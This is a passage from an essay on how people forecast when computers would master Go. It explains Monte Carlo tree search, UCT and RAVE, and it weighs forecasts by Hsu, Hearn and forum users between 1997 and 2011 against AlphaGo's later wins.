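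A claim of this kind pays a fixed amount, say $1, if it comes true and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 60 cents, people who think the chance is above 60% expect to gain by buying, and those who think it is lower expect to gain by selling. Someone who agreed with Hut and put the chance at 5% would collect 60 cents for selling the claim and expect to pay out 5 cents on average. Trading should move the price until the two sides balance, so one can read the price as a rough group estimate of the probability. The Gwern.net page *prediction market* gives the example of a coin toss, where a share that pays $2 for heads is worth $1, so people who can buy it for 99 cents will make money in the long run.

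The Foresight Exchange used play money, which weakens this reading. Players competed for standing in the game and lost no real money on careless trades. The long wait also meant that the price could stay wrong for years. A player who was sure that 60% was wrong could have tied up play money for 22 years to prove it, or used it on claims that settled within months.

Finney concluded that the players did not expect a computer champion soon, since the computers of 2020 would surely be far more powerful. That is reasonable, but the players were also far more optimistic than most people discussing Go in 1997. Hut's article had appeared only three weeks earlier. A 60% chance before 2020 puts the players' median date before 2020. If the chance had been the same every year, it would have been about 4% a year, with a median in 2014.

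The claim came true in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, if he counts as the champion, as he does on computer-go.info. Otherwise it came true in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Either way, the players had correctly put the probability above 50%, and the win came more than two years before the deadline. But one correct forecast at 60% is only slightly better than a coin toss. Later prices are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the price fell when programs stalled after 2000 or rose after 2006.

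### Shodan against the champion

The median forecast for shodan in 1997 was 2010, which was within about a year of what happened. Hut's forecast for beating the champion was too late, as was Levy's forecast of 2035, but the players on the Foresight Exchange were not too late. Cook's respondents may also have been too late, but it is impossible to tell without their answers.

The survey's accuracy was also partly luck. Wedd recalls that he thought Cook was the favourite when Cook and Tromp made the bet in 1997, but that Tromp was the favourite by about 2006 because progress had stalled. Then a new search method appeared, and programs gained several grades in three or four years. Probably few of the people who predicted 2010 had imagined a long standstill followed by a sudden jump.

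Because of the jump, past progress was a poor guide to how long the remaining improvement would take. Programs improved from between 10 and 5½ kyu in 1997 to shodan in 2009, an average of roughly half a grade to a grade a year. A professional 9 dan is eight grades above shodan on Wedd's scale. At the average pace, a program would have reached that level between about 2019 and 2026, but AlphaGo had reached it by March 2016.

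Few of the forum users who discussed the bet expected such fast progress. Mike Novack wrote in 2010 that it was "close to certain" that programs would not match a high-ranking professional any time soon, even after another breakthrough as big as the last one. Magicwand, a strong amateur, said that no computer would beat them in their lifetime, but by the 2012 rematch they had shortened this to the next 20 years.

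## How Monte Carlo tree search worked and how much stronger it made programs

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Go programs began to use in 2006, made them much stronger. An MCTS program judges a position by playing it out to the end many times, with largely random moves, and counting how often each side wins. It uses the counts to decide which moves to examine more closely. Programmers don't have to write an evaluation function, because the rules of Go determine who has won a finished game.

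### Judging a position by random games

In the simplest kind of playout, both sides make random legal moves until neither has a useful move left. The only Go knowledge required is a rule against filling one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Without this rule, both sides would keep killing their own groups and the game would go on too long.

Rémi Coulom, the French programmer who wrote Crazy Stone, said in a talk in Japan that it takes about 10,000 playouts to measure a move's winning rate to within one percentage point (*Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, 2007). The error shrinks with the square root of the number of playouts, so halving it takes four times as many.

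*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), an overview of the method, explains why random playouts are more useful than a fixed way of playing, even in a game as precise as Go. If simulated players always made the same move in the same position, every playout from a given position would be identical. Even if they chose well in 90% of positions, any mistake in that playout would recur every time. Random moves spread the mistakes over many different playouts. They also help distinguish positions that most sensible play would win from positions that only one exact sequence wins, which is useful against opponents who make mistakes too.

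Bernd Brügmann tried this in 1993 with a program called Gobble. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) put its strength at about 25 kyu, and few people followed it up for years. Random playouts alone have a serious flaw. Suppose a move threatens to capture a large group, but the opponent can save the group with one particular reply. A random opponent with 200 moves to choose from will usually miss that reply, so the threat wins most of its playouts even if it is a wasted move.

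### The four steps

MCTS deals with this flaw by keeping a record of earlier playouts. The program stores positions in a tree, with the current position at the root. For each move in the tree it counts the playouts that went through the move and how many of them were wins. It then repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting at the root, it descends the tree, choosing at each position a move that has done well so far or that it has hardly tried.
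2. When it reaches a position that is not in the tree, it adds that position as a new node.
3. It runs a playout from there to the end of the game.
4. It adds the result to the counts of every move on the path back up to the root, and discards the moves of the playout.

In the example of the threatened group, the saving reply soon enters the tree. It does well for the opponent, so the program sends more and more playouts through it, and the threat's winning rate falls.

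The tree grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. The program can also stop at any time and still have a reasonable move. Wang and Gelly (2007), in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, contrast this with alpha-beta search, which may not have looked at some moves if it has to stop early.

### A choice among three moves

The first step needs a rule for dividing playouts between moves that look good and moves that the program knows little about. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences took theirs from a problem about slot machines. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best average so far may never discover that another machine, which happened to pay nothing on the first try, is better. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every position in the tree as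 a row of such machines, one for each move. Their rule, UCT, selects the move with the highest value of

W/N + c × √(ln T / N)

where

- N is the number of playouts that have gone through the move,
- W is how many of those the player making the move has won,
- T is the number of playouts through the position, counting all its moves,
- ln is the natural logarithm, and
- c is a constant that the programmer sets.

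The first term is the move's average result. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the move receives more playouts and grows slowly while other moves receive them. A larger c makes the program explore more.

Coulom's slides show a position with three moves that have won 3 of 9 playouts, 2 of 6 and 9 of 15. That makes T = 30 and ln T about 3.40. With c = 1, the scores are:

| Move | Wins / playouts | Average | Bonus | Score |
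|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / 9 | 0.333 | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| B | 2 / 6 | 0.333 | 0.753 | 1.086 |
| C | 9 / 15 | 0.600 | 0.476 | 1.076 |

B gets the next playout, although C has won far more often. If B loses, its score drops to 0.986 and the program tries C next. If B wins, its score rises to 1.129 and the program tries B again. With c = 0.5, the program would have chosen C for this playout, because C would have scored 0.838 and B 0.710.

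Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of settling on a wrong move falls to zero as the number of playouts grows, but this does not explain why UCT worked in Go. They tested it on artificial game trees and a sailing problem. On the game trees, the number of playouts it needed to find the right move was roughly the square root of the number of possible sequences. Go has 10^360 sequences, so it would need 10^180 playouts. Real programs ran thousands or perhaps millions, so they depended on UCT making good choices with far too few playouts for the guarantee to matter.

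### Why programs play the most-visited move

When time runs out, Kocsis and Szepesvári's version picks the move with the best average result. Go programs often play the move with the most playouts instead. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) gives this second rule as its example.

Schaeffer and colleagues compare a move that has won 7 playouts out of 10 with one that has won 65,000 out of 100,000. The first has the higher average, but its standard error is about 14 percentage points, against 0.15 for the second. With 200 moves on offer, several poor ones could win 7 out of 10 by luck. A move only collects 100,000 playouts if it keeps doing well, so a high count is a sign that it has survived a lot of testing. (Schaeffer and colleagues give the standard rule as the most wins, which nearly always selects the same move.)

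In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom (2006) measured how large the effect of luck could be by comparing ways of estimating the score of a position on the 9 by 9 board. He treated the result of a search twice as long as the true score. After 128 playouts, taking the value of the best-looking move overestimated the score by an average of 37 points, on a board with 81 points. Averaging all the playouts underestimated it by about 3. After 262,144 playouts, both errors were well under a point.

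### Sharing results between moves

UCT learns about each move in each position separately, which is slow when there are 200 moves. Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang and others in France wrote MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT, and added a shortcut called rapid action value estimation, or RAVE.

RAVE counts a playout as evidence about a move if the same player made that move at any later point in the game. After a handful of playouts, nearly every point on the board has a RAVE average. Gobble had used the same idea without a tree. The average is often misleading, because a move that saves a group now is worthless once the group is gone. MoGo therefore mixed the two averages, giving RAVE a weight of β and the move's own record a weight of 1 − β. One of its formulas was

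β = √(k / (3n + k))

where n is the number of playouts through the position and k is a constant. With k = 1,000, RAVE starts with all the weight, has half of it after 1,000 playouts and 18% after 10,000.

Gelly and Silver tested RAVE on the 9 by 9 board against GNU Go, an open-source program of the older kind, playing 2,300 games for each setting. With 3,000 playouts a move, MoGo won 24% of its games without RAVE and between 50% and 60% with it. They then gave each new move a starting estimate, which was learned from games the computer played against itself and given the same weight as about 50 playouts. This raised the winning rate to 69%.

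They also found that, with RAVE, the best value of c was zero. RAVE kept updating its estimates for moves that the program had not chosen, so the program hardly needed a bonus for trying them. The program that brought UCT to Go therefore played best without the second half of the UCT formula, at least up to the tens of thousands of playouts a move that they could test thoroughly.

### Putting Go knowledge into the playouts

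MoGo also used rules to choose moves in its playouts. If the opponent's last move threatened to capture stones immediately, the simulated player tried to save them. Otherwise it checked the eight points around that move for one that fitted a small pattern, such as cutting two groups apart. If it found none, it captured stones if it could and otherwise moved at random.

Wang and Gelly reported that their first version, with nearly random playouts, was rated 1647 on the Computer Go Server, where programs play one another. A later version was rated close to 2200, and they credited much of the gain to patterns that guided playout replies near the last move. Using these patterns all over the board made the playouts less accurate. Sequences of plausible local replies helped, even when a better move was available elsewhere. Making the simulated players stronger could weaken the program, because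 more predictable players repeat the same mistakes.

Knowledge mattered even more on the full board. According to Coulom's slides, Crazy Stone ranked about 30 kyu on KGS, which is beginner level, when it used tree search with hardly any Go knowledge. It reached 2 kyu with patterns learned from human games. It used the patterns to guide its playouts and to choose which moves to consider first in the tree.

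Müller, who helped write Fuego, considered the knowledge in the playouts and the tree much more important than the slot-machine formula, as did Couëtoux and Teytaud, who wrote with him. Their account explains the progress on the full board better than Schaeffer and colleagues' description of Fuego as a "know-nothing machine", which is fair for the basic method but misleading about that progress. The knowledge was easier to supply than the rules of the 1990s, since a program could learn it from game records. A bad pattern also did less damage, because later playouts could correct the mistake if it favoured a poor move.

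### From Crazy Stone to MoGo

Coulom presented his method at a conference in Turin in May 2006, and Crazy Stone won the 9 by 9 tournament at that year's Computer Olympiad. Crazy Stone was not yet clearly better than the older programs. In 100-game matches against GNU Go on an ordinary PC, it won 25% of games with four minutes a game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen, while GNU Go used about 22 seconds a game. Crazy Stone was stronger in whole-board play but lost to long tactical sequences.

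In 2006 Coulom, who invented the method, did not expect it to transfer directly to the full board, where he wrote that a search of the whole position "does not seem reasonable". Eighteen months later his own program was searching this way and had reached 2 kyu. Since even he underestimated the method, it is understandable that outsiders did not foresee its progress.

MoGo entered its first tournaments in July 2006 with a 9 by 9 rating of 1650, and by early August it was the top program on the Computer Go Server, at 1920 (Gelly, Wang and colleagues, *MoGo*, 2006). In 2007 it won the full-board tournament at the Computer Olympiad. Gelly and Silver give 9 by 9 ratings of 1800 for GNU Go and Many Faces in 2006, 2500 for MoGo and Crazy Stone in 2007, and 2700 for the best programs of 2009 and 2010. On this scale, a program rated 700 points above its opponent wins about 98% of their games.

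### What faster computers now bought

Monte Carlo tree search mattered to forecasters mainly because programs now became stronger on faster computers, which let them run more playouts and build a larger tree. The British Go Association describes Moore's law as "working with the programmers again".

Gelly and Silver reported that on the small board, MoGo won 69% of its games against GNU Go with 3,000 playouts a move and 82% with 10,000. With ten minutes a game, which allowed between 20,000 and 300,000 playouts a move, it won 92%. On the 13 by 13 board, each doubling of computing power added about 100 Elo points, enough to win 64% of games against the slower version. Gelly and Silver suspected that the gain was even larger on the full board.

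Faster processors were not the main reason for the progress after 2006. A grade on KGS is worth roughly 230 Elo points, so if each doubling of computer speed adds 100 points, gaining a grade takes 2.3 doublings. At one doubling every two years, that would take four or five years. Gelly and Silver found that the best programs were gaining more than a grade a year. Better software, along with larger machines, must account for most of the difference. The 100-point figure comes from games between programs, so it may not hold for games against people.

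Larger machines were an easy way to get more playouts, since different processors could run them at the same time. MoGo was running on a supercomputer when it beat the professional Kim Myungwan with a nine-stone handicap in 2008. But playouts that run simultaneously cannot use one another's results, so a thousand run at once improve play less than a thousand run in sequence. The method also misjudged certain kinds of fight, however many processors it used.

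### Results on the 9 by 9 board

MoGo first beat a professional on the small board in 2007, when it won a game against Guo Juan, a 5 dan, with ten minutes a side. In March 2008 it won one of three even games against Catalin Taranu, also a professional 5 dan. According to computer-go.info, the 256-core computer MoGo was meant to use worked only in the game that MoGo won.

Fuego, playing White and running on 80 processor cores, beat Chou Chun-hsun on 22 August 2009. It was the first win by a program against a professional 9 dan in an even game. Chou won the other game of the two-game match. In October he beat a version of MoGo running on 32 quad-core processors by two games to one. MoGo won the game with 45 minutes a side and lost those with 10 and 15 minutes, so its win did not depend on a fast game.

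These results show that programs could beat top professionals on the small board, but not that they were their equals. The four largest events of 2011 on computer-go.info give a better idea:

| 2011 | Program | Conditions | Professionals' wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MoGoTW | 30 minutes a side, 16 to 24 cores | 7–1 |
| March | MoGoTW | 30 minutes a side | 14–7 |
| June | MoGoTW | 64 cores | 21–9 |
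| June | several programs | 12 cores or more | 6–2 |

Altogether the programs won 19 games out of 67, or 28%, and many of their opponents were professionals of 5 dan or below. In some of the March games, MoGoTW also had an extra point of compensation for playing White. Even the 2014 judgment by Schaeffer and colleagues that the top programs were on a par with the best humans at 9 by 9 seems too favorable. Zen, one of the strongest programs, lost all six of its games against three professionals at an event in November 2012 and all four against two others in February 2014.

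### KGS ratings on the full board

The full-board ratings on KGS are better evidence of steady progress, because they come from many games against people. Gelly and Silver count a program as reaching a grade when it first holds that grade for 20 games in a row. They put the best programs of the older kind at 5 kyu, and *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* puts them at 6 kyu. Both ratings are somewhat stronger than the 8 or 9 kyu that other observers gave such programs between 2000 and 2006.

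| Date | Program | KGS grade |
|---|---|---|
| Before MCTS | Many Faces and others | 5 or 6 kyu |
| 2007 | MoGo, Crazy Stone | 2 kyu |
| 2009 | Zen | 1 dan |
| August 2010 | Zen | 3 dan |
| Early 2011 | Zen | 4 dan |
| June 2011 | Zen, fast games | 5 dan |
| January 2012 | Zen, slow games | 5 dan |

Programs improved from 5 or 6 kyu to 5 dan, a gain of nine or ten grades, in about five years. In early 2011, Zen's grade of 4 dan already put it in the top 5% of the roughly 30,000 players with a grade on KGS.

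Some of Zen's progress may have come from hardware. It ran on eight cores at a public event in August 2009, and on a cluster of 26 faster cores at another in November 2010. Allowing for clock speeds, its computing power doubled a little over two times. At 100 Elo points per doubling, that is worth about one grade. If Zen's KGS accounts ran on similar machines, most of its improvement would still have come from better software.

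The last two rows of the table show why game speed matters. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, yoyoma (2011) reported that Crazy Stone had reached 5 dan for a few days before slipping back to 4, and that an account called Zen19D had then reached 5 dan and seemed to be staying there. Zen19D played fast games. A poster in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) gives its time limit as 15 seconds a move, with eight chances to overrun and no other thinking time. The slower account, Zen19S, played games with 20 minutes for each player and then 30 seconds a move, and did not reach 5 dan until January 2012.

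So Zen was about a grade stronger in fast games than in slow ones for most of that time. A program runs fewer playouts when it has less time, but the time pressure apparently weakens human players more. The difference also explains why *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists Zen at only 4 dan for 2011. The rating from slow games is the right one for comparison with a professional match, in which players may have hours to think.

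The programs kept improving longer than many players had expected. In March 2012 the forum user hyperpape recalled that "a lot of us" had thought programs would jump into the dan grades and then stall.

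## Forecasts from computing power, 2007 to 2009

Once Go programs got stronger on faster machines, forecasters could use a method that had worked for chess. They could estimate how much computing power a champion-level program would need, then use Moore's law to predict when it would be available. Using this method, Feng-hsiung Hsu forecast ten years in October 2007, and Bob Hearn forecast 32 years in August 2008.

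### Hsu's plan for a chess-style machine

Hsu had helped build Deep Blue at IBM and then moved to Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using the same exhaustive search as Deep Blue. He was organising a student project to test the idea and admitted that he had a personal stake in it. He recalled that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and that it took forty.

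Hsu was optimistic mainly because of the history of computer chess. Until the late 1970s, most chess programmers tried to make their programs consider only sensible moves, as people do, and the programs stayed at the level of an ordinary tournament player. Then a program called Chess 4.x examined every move, and after that programs got stronger as they got faster. Searching one move deeper added 200 to 300 rating points. Hsu thought that Go programmers, who dismissed brute force, were repeating the chess programmers' mistake.

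Hsu wanted the machine to look 12 moves ahead in every line, as Deep Blue had. With 200 legal moves a turn, perfect alpha-beta pruning reduces the tree from 200^12 positions to 200^6, which is still about 20,000 times as many as in chess. So he added null-move pruning. The program has one side pass, giving the opponent two moves in a row, and searches the result to a reduced depth. If the side that passed is still doing well, a real move would presumably have done better, and the program drops the branch. In chess this occasionally fails because passing is illegal and in some positions every legal move does harm. The problem does not arise in Go, where players may always pass.

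According to Hsu, also using the null-move trick inside the reduced searches cuts the effective number of moves per turn to the fourth root of the real number. That would cut the Go tree to 200^3, or 8 million positions. Deep Blue did not use null moves, and with 38 moves a turn its tree had about 38^6, or 3 billion positions. On these figures the Go tree is nearly 400 times smaller than the chess tree, though Hsu claimed only that it would grow no faster.

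The remaining problem was the evaluation function. Hsu estimated that a program might have to search between 1,000 and a million positions to decide whether one group of stones lives. A typical game has more than ten such groups at once, and because they affect one another, evaluating a whole position could in the worst case require searching a million to the tenth power positions. He proposed storing the result of each local search with a map of the points it depended on, and reusing the result until somebody played on one of those points. Chess programmers had tried this and gained nothing, since the bookkeeping took as much time as it saved. Hsu expected it to work better in Go, where most fights occupy a small part of a large board. With luck, evaluating a whole position would then require no more searching than settling a single group, at most a million positions.

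To search a million positions for each evaluation and still build a tree as big as Deep Blue's, Hsu's machine would have to be a million times as fast. Deep Blue had searched 200 million positions a second. Hsu expected a factor of 100 from better chips, another 100 from running 480 of them together and a third 100 from ten years of Moore's law. Together these would allow more than 100 trillion positions a second. He then wrote that his "gut feeling" was that a trillion a second would be enough, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

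### What the Go programmers replied

Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, told the computer-go mailing list about the article. Several programmers there had already tried null moves. Erik van der Werf said that the method made the search tree in his program Magog much smaller but consistently weakened its play. Magnus Persson's program Viking searched deeper with it but got no stronger. Rémi Coulom and Don Dailey, who ran the Computer Go Server, both blamed the reduced search depth after the pass. Threats in Go often take a long time to develop, so a shallow search will miss them and wrongly rate a position as safe.

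Eric Boesch doubted that null moves would prune much. In the opening, nearly every move is far better than passing, so a player's position rarely still looks good after a pass. Boesch estimated that for roughly the first 20 moves of a game, the program would have to search six moves deep before it could prune many branches, and Hsu's search was only 12 moves deep. He also pointed to a test of the general approach, a chess-style Go program by Chrilly Donninger, a top chess programmer, and Peter Woitke, a successful Go programmer. At last report, it was about 600 Elo points below the best programs even on the 9 by 9 board.

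Boesch's best objection applies to Hsu's evaluation function. Exact search often cannot feasibly prove what a person can see at a glance. A single black stone in the centre of an empty board can obviously live, but Boesch bet that nobody would prove it within five years, even with a computer's help. He wrote that a hundred random playouts might give the right answer in positions like this. If he was right, a machine that used search to settle every group would be examining 100 trillion positions a second to answer questions that a Monte Carlo program could answer well enough with very little computation.

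Hsu had guessed in a sidebar that Monte Carlo methods "won't play a significant role" in beating the best players on the full board. Chris Fant thought Hsu "loses credibility" by saying so, because Monte Carlo programs had already caught up with older kinds of programs on the full board and gained more from faster hardware. Dailey called Monte Carlo "the best thing going right now".

Steve Uurtamo sided with Hsu. He estimated that programs were still about 15 stones weaker than the best humans, and pointed out that all the measurements of how strength grew with computing power came from the weak end of that range, a stretch short enough for almost any curve to look straight. Dailey replied that people had predicted for decades that chess programs would stop gaining from faster computers, but the gains had tapered only slightly. He saw no reason for Go programs to stop gaining either, and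 thought that special hardware could already produce a program in the low dan grades.

Yet Dailey also guessed that no computer would beat the best players for "a few decades", and that the winning technique would probably be new. Although he was one of the strongest believers in Monte Carlo search, he gave a much later date than Hsu, who had no faith in it. Dailey had seen that strength rose steadily with computing power, but programs were still far weaker than the best players.

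Early in the discussion, Fotland doubted that Monte Carlo programs were as strong against people as their results against other programs suggested. Within hours Boesch told him that Crazy Stone and one version of MoGo held 2 kyu ratings on KGS, and Fotland conceded that they were stronger than Many Faces, which he rated at 4 to 6 kyu. He told Shotwell (2010), in *2010 Super Computer Go*, that he had thought the method worked only on the small board until Crazy Stone won a full-board tournament. In early 2008 he rewrote Many Faces around UCT, tried more than 400 variations in half a year, and won both the 9 by 9 and the full-board events at that year's Computer Olympiad.

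Players less involved in programming were even more doubtful. A commenter on *I wasn't sure it would ever happen*, a 2007 blog post about UCT, put MoGo at about 3 kyu. The commenter had only become less confident that a shodan (1 dan) program was more than a decade away. Zen reached shodan in 2009.

Hsu's ten years ended in October 2017, five months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, so his date was right. He was wrong about the method, because AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks and needed far less search than he had expected. In its match against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, whereas Hsu had planned for a million times more than Deep Blue. His accurate date is therefore not evidence for his argument. The critics on the list were right about null moves and mostly right about Monte Carlo search, but Dailey's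 date was much less accurate than Hsu's.

### MoGo against Kim Myungwan

On 7 August 2008, at the US Go Congress in Portland, Oregon, MoGo beat Kim Myungwan, a professional 8 dan, by 1½ points with nine handicap stones. Bob Hearn, an artificial intelligence researcher at Dartmouth College who was in the audience, wrote in *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008) that most of those present were shocked, since they had assumed the computer would be slaughtered as usual. In the last match to get so much attention, in 1997, Janice Kim, then a professional 1 dan, had beaten Handtalk after giving it 25 stones.

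MoGo ran on part of Huygens, a Dutch supercomputer in Amsterdam. The Mogo Team said it used 25 of the machine's 104 nodes, with 800 processor cores and a speed of nearly 15 teraflops (trillion calculations a second). They gave Deep Blue's speed as 11 gigaflops, which makes MoGo's hardware more than 1,300 times as fast.

Kim told the American Go E-Journal (2008) that he had "no chance" at nine stones and that even eight would be difficult. He rated MoGo at "two or maybe three dan", with some moves worthy of a 5 dan. By Wedd's rules, a professional 8 dan counts as amateur 8⅔ dan and a nine-stone handicap is worth 8½ stones, so MoGo's win is a performance of about 1 kyu, lower than Kim's estimate.

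Either figure warrants caution. Kim used only about 11 minutes of thinking time, as a reader of the American Go E-Journal pointed out, while MoGo used about 50. He had also played three faster games against MoGo, winning easily when it took nine and eleven stones and losing by 3½ points when it took twelve. Programs on KGS did better against amateurs in fast games, but Kim hardly needed the extra time in the long game, whereas MoGo could use it to run several times as many playouts.

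People disagreed about how much the win meant. GameSpot's *Pro go player beaten by AI* called it an even more alarming milestone than Deep Blue's victory. A press release from Maastricht University, NCF, NWO Physical Sciences and SARA, the Dutch organisations behind the program and its computer, falsely described it as the first victory of a computer over a human at Go. Peter St. John, an amateur 1 dan, wrote the next day that it was not "really historic". Kim could have given him nine stones too, and he compared the handicap to starting a chess game without a queen. His criticism of MoGo's level was reasonable, but forecasters cared more about how quickly the handicap was shrinking.

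David Doshay, the programmer who had suggested the match, made a forecast on this basis. The E-Journal first quoted him as saying that programs had improved nine stones "in just a year" and that the next nine would come quickly. Four days later it printed a correction: Doshay had said that programs had gained seven to nine stones in the last few years, so the next nine would surely come within a decade. He meant that computers would by then play professionals in even games, and he said explicitly that he was not predicting an unbeatable program. AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui seven years later, so Doshay's forecast was correct and, if anything, too cautious.

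### Hearn's 32 years

Hearn used the same match to make a very different estimate, which he sent to the computer-go list that August and again in February 2009. As Hearn set it out:

1. One of MoGo's programmers had said that doubling the computation let the program win 63% of its games against the version without the extra computation.
2. A 63% winning rate is worth about half a handicap stone, so a full stone takes two doublings, or four times the computation.
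3. Computers double in speed every two years, so a stone takes four years.
4. Kim thought that eight stones would be hard for him. Making up eight stones therefore takes 32 years.

The arithmetic is right. Four to the eighth power is 65,536, or 16 doublings, which would take until 2040 at two years each. By then, a supercomputer comparable to MoGo's would be as strong as Kim.

Half a stone per doubling is slightly generous. On the KGS scale, a 63% winning rate is worth about 0.4 stones, so gaining eight stones would take 20 doublings. The assumed doubling time under Moore's law matters even more. Many people used 18 months, which would bring Hearn's date forward by eight years.

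Hearn named two larger problems with his forecast. He had assumed that the 63% would hold indefinitely, which was optimistic, especially against opponents other than a weaker copy of the same program. He had also assumed that the Monte Carlo method would not improve, which was pessimistic. He guessed that better algorithms might gain a few stones and shorten the wait by perhaps a decade, to about 2030.

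A decade was probably too small an allowance. In a June 2009 discussion on the list that included Ian (2009), one participant cited an estimate that software had contributed about as much as hardware to progress in chess, and saw no reason why Go should be different. Ian gave the example of modern chess programs that played at grandmaster level on 500-megahertz processors like those in handheld devices. If software had contributed as much as hardware to progress in Go, the wait would have been half as long.

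| Assumptions | Hardware doublings | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearn's own | 16 | 32 | 2040 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 16 | 24 | 2032 |
| 0.4 stones per doubling, every two years | 20 | 40 | 2048 |
| Software matches hardware, doubling every two years | 8 | 16 | 2024 |
| Software matches hardware, doubling every 18 months | 8 | 12 | 2020 |

All of these dates are too late, though the last is only about four years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

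### Bigger machines and better algorithms

In August 2008, one respondent argued for a forecast closer to ten years than 32. The respondent preferred the 18-month doubling and noted that MoGo had run on a computer far smaller than the largest available. The team had almost obtained a machine with 3,000 cores, which by Hearn's rule would have added nearly another stone, and the biggest supercomputers had 65,000 or 128,000 processors. As Go programs became more famous, their developers could expect to borrow better hardware.

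The reply then assumed that a top-end machine would be a thousand times as powerful as MoGo's, and equated this with 4^4, or four of the eight stones. But 4^4 is only 256, while 4^5 is 1,024, so a thousandfold increase is worth five stones. The error understated the author's case. Ten years of 18-month doublings would add another 3.3 stones, for a total of 8.3, so the program would catch Kim by 2018 with no improvement in its algorithm.

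The thousandfold increase is harder to defend. A computer with 128,000 processors has 160 times as many as MoGo used, which would add 3.7 stones if each were as fast as one of MoGo's cores and the program could use them all equally well. The program probably couldn't use them that well. The MoGo team had written that machines with few cores in each node, such as IBM's Blue Gene, would be less efficient for their program than Huygens. Even under these favourable assumptions, ten years of faster hardware brings the total to seven stones, so better algorithms would have to add the eighth, a modest gain for a decade.

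There was also no guarantee that anyone would lend a Go programmer the world's largest computer. But the general point was good, because Hearn had calculated when a machine that ranked as high in its time as MoGo's would be strong enough, and a forecast of the first win should allow for somebody using a much bigger one. Multiplying 15 teraflops by 65,536 gives about one exaflop, which the fastest supercomputer reached in 2022, 18 years before Hearn's date.

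### The poll of February 2009

Hearn sent his calculation to the list again because he was about to give a talk in Chicago at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). This time he also asked how long it would take a computer to beat any professional in an even game, and how long before one could routinely beat the best. Asking these questions separately was an improvement on most earlier polls and forecasts.

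Fotland replied that there would be serious improvements in the algorithms. He had spent the previous year testing hundreds of them. Another participant agreed, saying "we are hardly scratching the surface". That person also expected computer designers to get much more out of each transistor once they stopped depending on ordinary PC processors, and thought the combination would make professional-level programs possible within 20 years. That date is about ten years earlier than Hearn's calculation, but still 13 years later than the first win over a professional.

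A game at the AAAS meeting supported Fotland. Hearn (2009) reported that Many Faces, with seven handicap stones, beat James Kerwin, a professional 1 dan, by 4½ points at a press briefing. By Wedd's rules, this is a performance of about 1 kyu, almost the same as MoGo's against Kim six months earlier. But Many Faces ran on 32 cores, while MoGo had used 800. That 25-fold difference is 4.6 doublings, which would take nine years under Moore's law and is worth 2.3 stones by Hearn's rule.

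This comparison rests on one game by each program, with different kinds of processor, so it could easily be wrong by a stone or two. The scoring rules also helped Many Faces. It played by a version of the Chinese rules that gives White no compensation for handicap stones. Under the KGS rules, Kerwin would have received a point for each of the seven stones, and the same final position would have been a 2½-point loss for the program. Many Faces might have played differently under those rules, but its win was clearly narrow.

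Other results cast doubt on Hearn's assumption that more computation would keep adding strength. Olivier Teytaud of the MoGo team told Shotwell in May 2010 that MoGo had beaten a top professional with seven handicap stones and a young professional with six. He added that nobody had reproduced these results and that he thought seven stones were still too few against top professionals. Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues drew the same conclusion in *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* from a 2009 event with four of the main programs, and blamed weaknesses that programmers understood but had not solved.

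One such weakness was the race to capture, in which two groups surround each other and the one with more empty points beside it usually wins. People count the points. Monte Carlo programs simulated the many orders in which the players could fill them, and could not detect that most of these orders were equivalent. They also had trouble when several fights were unfinished at once. A faster version of MoGo could keep winning 63% of its games against a slower one while both misjudged the same positions, in which a professional would beat either of them. Uurtamo's worry about extrapolating from the weak end of the scale was therefore more reasonable than it had looked in 2007.

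Hearn thought 32 years was "surprisingly long"; ten seemed "intuitively reasonable" to him. He also said that if it did take 32 years, general-purpose artificial intelligence would arrive first. Unlike George Johnson in 1997, he did not expect a winning program to need anything like human thought. St. John (2009), in *Wired article about Go machine*, quoted him as saying, "We just threw brute force at a program we thought required intellect." After the Chicago talk, he explained to Torrice (2009), in the interview *Robert Hearn, computer scientist*, that people build up a picture of which stones are strong and how far their influence reaches, while computers need a lot of analysis to work this out and often get it wrong.

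His intuitive forecast of ten years was much more accurate than the 32 years he calculated. AlphaGo had beaten both Lee Sedol and Ke Jie before August 2018, ten years after the Portland match. But he gave no argument for the ten-year forecast, so anyone who asked for his reasons would have received the 32-year calculation. By his own rule, Moore's law accounted for only about two of the eight stones by March 2016, and the rest came from larger machines and better methods.

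## Extrapolated ratings and the Turing centenary poll, 2011 to 2013

Hsu and Hearn both had to estimate how much computing power a champion-level program would need. By 2011, Zen and its rivals had been rated on KGS for years, so forecasters could instead plot the ratings over time, fit a line, and see when it would reach the level of the best professionals.

In *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, writes that Hsu had drawn a similar graph for chess in 1989. Hsu plotted the strength of chess computers against their speed and used the graph to predict what a machine would need to beat the world champion. Pascutto thinks nobody would have drawn such a graph for Go in 2006, because the champions were too far ahead. On Wedd's scale, the best programs were then 13 or 14 stones below a professional 9 dan. When Zen reached 4 dan in early 2011, the gap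 was five stones.

### Yamashita's four years

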